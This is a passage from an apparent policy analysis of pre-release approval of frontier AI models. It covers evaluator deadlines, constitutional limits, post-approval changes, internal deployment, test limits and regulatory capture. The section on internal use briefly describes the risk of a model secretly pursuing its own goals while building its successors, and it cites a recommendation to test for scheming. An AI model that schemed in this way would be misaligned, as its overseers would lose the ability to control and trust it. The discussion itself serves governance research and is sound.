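The default also affects what companies want from the regulator. A developer that can release its model once the deadline passes benefits when evaluators are slow, so it might answer their questions slowly. A law could reduce this problem by stopping the clock until the developer replies. If the developer instead has to wait for approval, it has a reason to support a larger budget for evaluators, as drug companies did when they agreed to pay the FDA's fees in 1992. But an agency that faces no deadline has less reason to hurry, and a hostile government could delay a company's model indefinitely.

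Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its work or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. She accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason for not wanting one government body to control releases. Still, publicity and liability come too late to prevent some catastrophes. Anthropic's competing proposal would let the government block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. OpenAI has since gone further than its original evaluation plan by calling for shared safety standards that would determine when AI development should slow or stop.

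### Constitutional limits on approval

An American law that made developers wait before releasing a model would have to survive a challenge in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the text people produce with AI models and the algorithms used to train the models, but not the weights. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

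Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher think the government could require a licence for release. Courts may treat such a licence as a "prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it happens, and require four safeguards:

1. The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. The agency decides promptly.
3. The developer can ask a court to review the decision.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

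The second and fourth safeguards would make drug regulation hard to copy. The FDA can keep a drug off the market while it waits for more information, but an AI agency might have to decide quickly and show why a model was dangerous. A shortage of evaluators would then be a legal weakness as well as a safety problem. A short deadline with a limited extension would probably be easier to defend than an indefinite wait.

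Courts might not require these safeguards if they saw the rules as neutral towards the content of a model's output. If they decided the rules targeted particular content, the government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and had restricted no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods of resolving conflict. Some judges might find the risk of losing control over AI too speculative to meet this test.

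Congress would also have to act first. The Supreme Court has ruled that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and no agency has that authority over frontier AI. Once Congress granted it, an ordinary rule could take seven or eight months: up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 days of further review. Writing the rule and answering the comments would take more time, so the required tests might be out of date by the time the rule took effect. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps.

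Reporting laws may face similar challenges. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that requiring AI companies to disclose information might violate the First Amendment, and they describe California as an early test case.

### Products that change after approval

Carpenter and Ezell stress that developers and users can change what a model does after its evaluation, by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it do more. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes create a new product and whether evidence about one version applies to another. Researchers can combine results from thousands of patients when they all take the same molecule, but reports about a much-modified AI model may describe several different systems.

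OpenAI's framework would set thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. These would have to apply to the total change since the last evaluated version. Suppose a 5% increase in some measure of capability requires a new evaluation, and a developer makes ten updates that each raise the measure by 3%. If the rule compared each version only with the previous one, it would never require an evaluation, even though the measure had risen by 34%.

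Carpenter's learning model can accommodate changes to a product after testing by letting uncertainty grow again as they occur. The two-stage beta test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is harder to adapt, because the model has a single decision to release or withdraw and assumes that people will use the same product that was tested. Regulators would need to repeat the test after major changes.

Regulators would also have to enforce their conditions after approval, which has been difficult even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them after approval.

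### Use inside the company before release

A developer can use a model long before releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that only the developer can use the system. The authors, most of whom work at Apollo Research, expect the most advanced models to appear inside companies first. These models may have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive systems than the public versions.

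Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors. A company could also gain enormous economic or political power from a model that outsiders don't know about. Theft is another danger before release. A failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model immediately.

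A test just before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Suppose 40% of the expected harm from dangerous models comes from use inside companies before release, and a release test stops 80% of the dangerous models. The test then prevents 48% of the total expected harm, and a perfect test would prevent 60%.

Stricter release rules could also increase internal use. If a developer has to wait three months to sell a model, it may spend those months using the model for its own research. Stix and colleagues think competition may already lead companies to keep their best models to themselves. A regulator that controlled only public release could not stop internal use.

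Existing laws might cover some internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to mean more than public release. Some explicitly included internal use. Regulators in other industries already control dangerous products before they reach the market, for example by restricting who may handle certain biological agents. For AI companies, Stix and colleagues recommend testing models for scheming before internal use, limiting which staff and systems can use them, and reporting to selected government agencies.

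Models in which regulation applies only at release fit worst when a technology is dangerous before then. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit can cover development as well as deployment, and Li Gan's models of AI pacing include the danger of operating an AI system that the public can't yet use. Regulating development or internal use would require inspectors to see inside the company.

### Tests that don't reveal the truth

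In several models, a test or a period of use eventually reveals whether a product is dangerous. This is a reasonable simplification for common side effects. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, a trial with 5,000 patients would find five cases on average and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. The assumption fits AI catastrophes less well, because researchers can't run thousands of trials to see how often a model causes one.

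Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that financial regulators used before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI evaluators can also miss a danger that nobody imagined, and extra staff would help only if they thought of different scenarios.

The models of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues would need to allow for misleading results, while Carpenter's model and the detection model already assume imperfect evidence. A regulator that uses any model of danger needs an estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is, and experts may have no sound basis for one. The capacity inequality and Naito's queue results do not require this estimate. They can show that evaluators will fall behind, but not how much danger this creates.

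### Whose interests the regulator serves

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit guarantees society at least as much as the regulator's own best plan would, but this guarantee is weak if the regulator has the wrong aims. In the earlier two-period example, with a 60% chance that the technology is good, a regulator that counted only half of the possible losses would allow the technology immediately, and society's expected gain would be 0.38 instead of 0.54.

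Carpenter's model is more realistic in this respect because its regulator responds to political pressure. It can explain why officials might hurry one company's product and delay another's, but it doesn't show how to prevent this. Sexton's proposal to publish evaluations would make unequal treatment easier to spot, though some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

Industry can also influence a regulator by helping to write its tests. OpenAI's framework would have CAISI work with developers on ways to measure AI's contribution to AI research, using measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines such a measure also defines what counts as dangerous. CAISI would need developers' expertise and would probably have to hire people who had worked for them. Khan therefore wants the government to have the final say on the tests, publish the methods and have independent experts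 check them. She also recommends rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods for staff who move between CAISI and the companies it evaluates.
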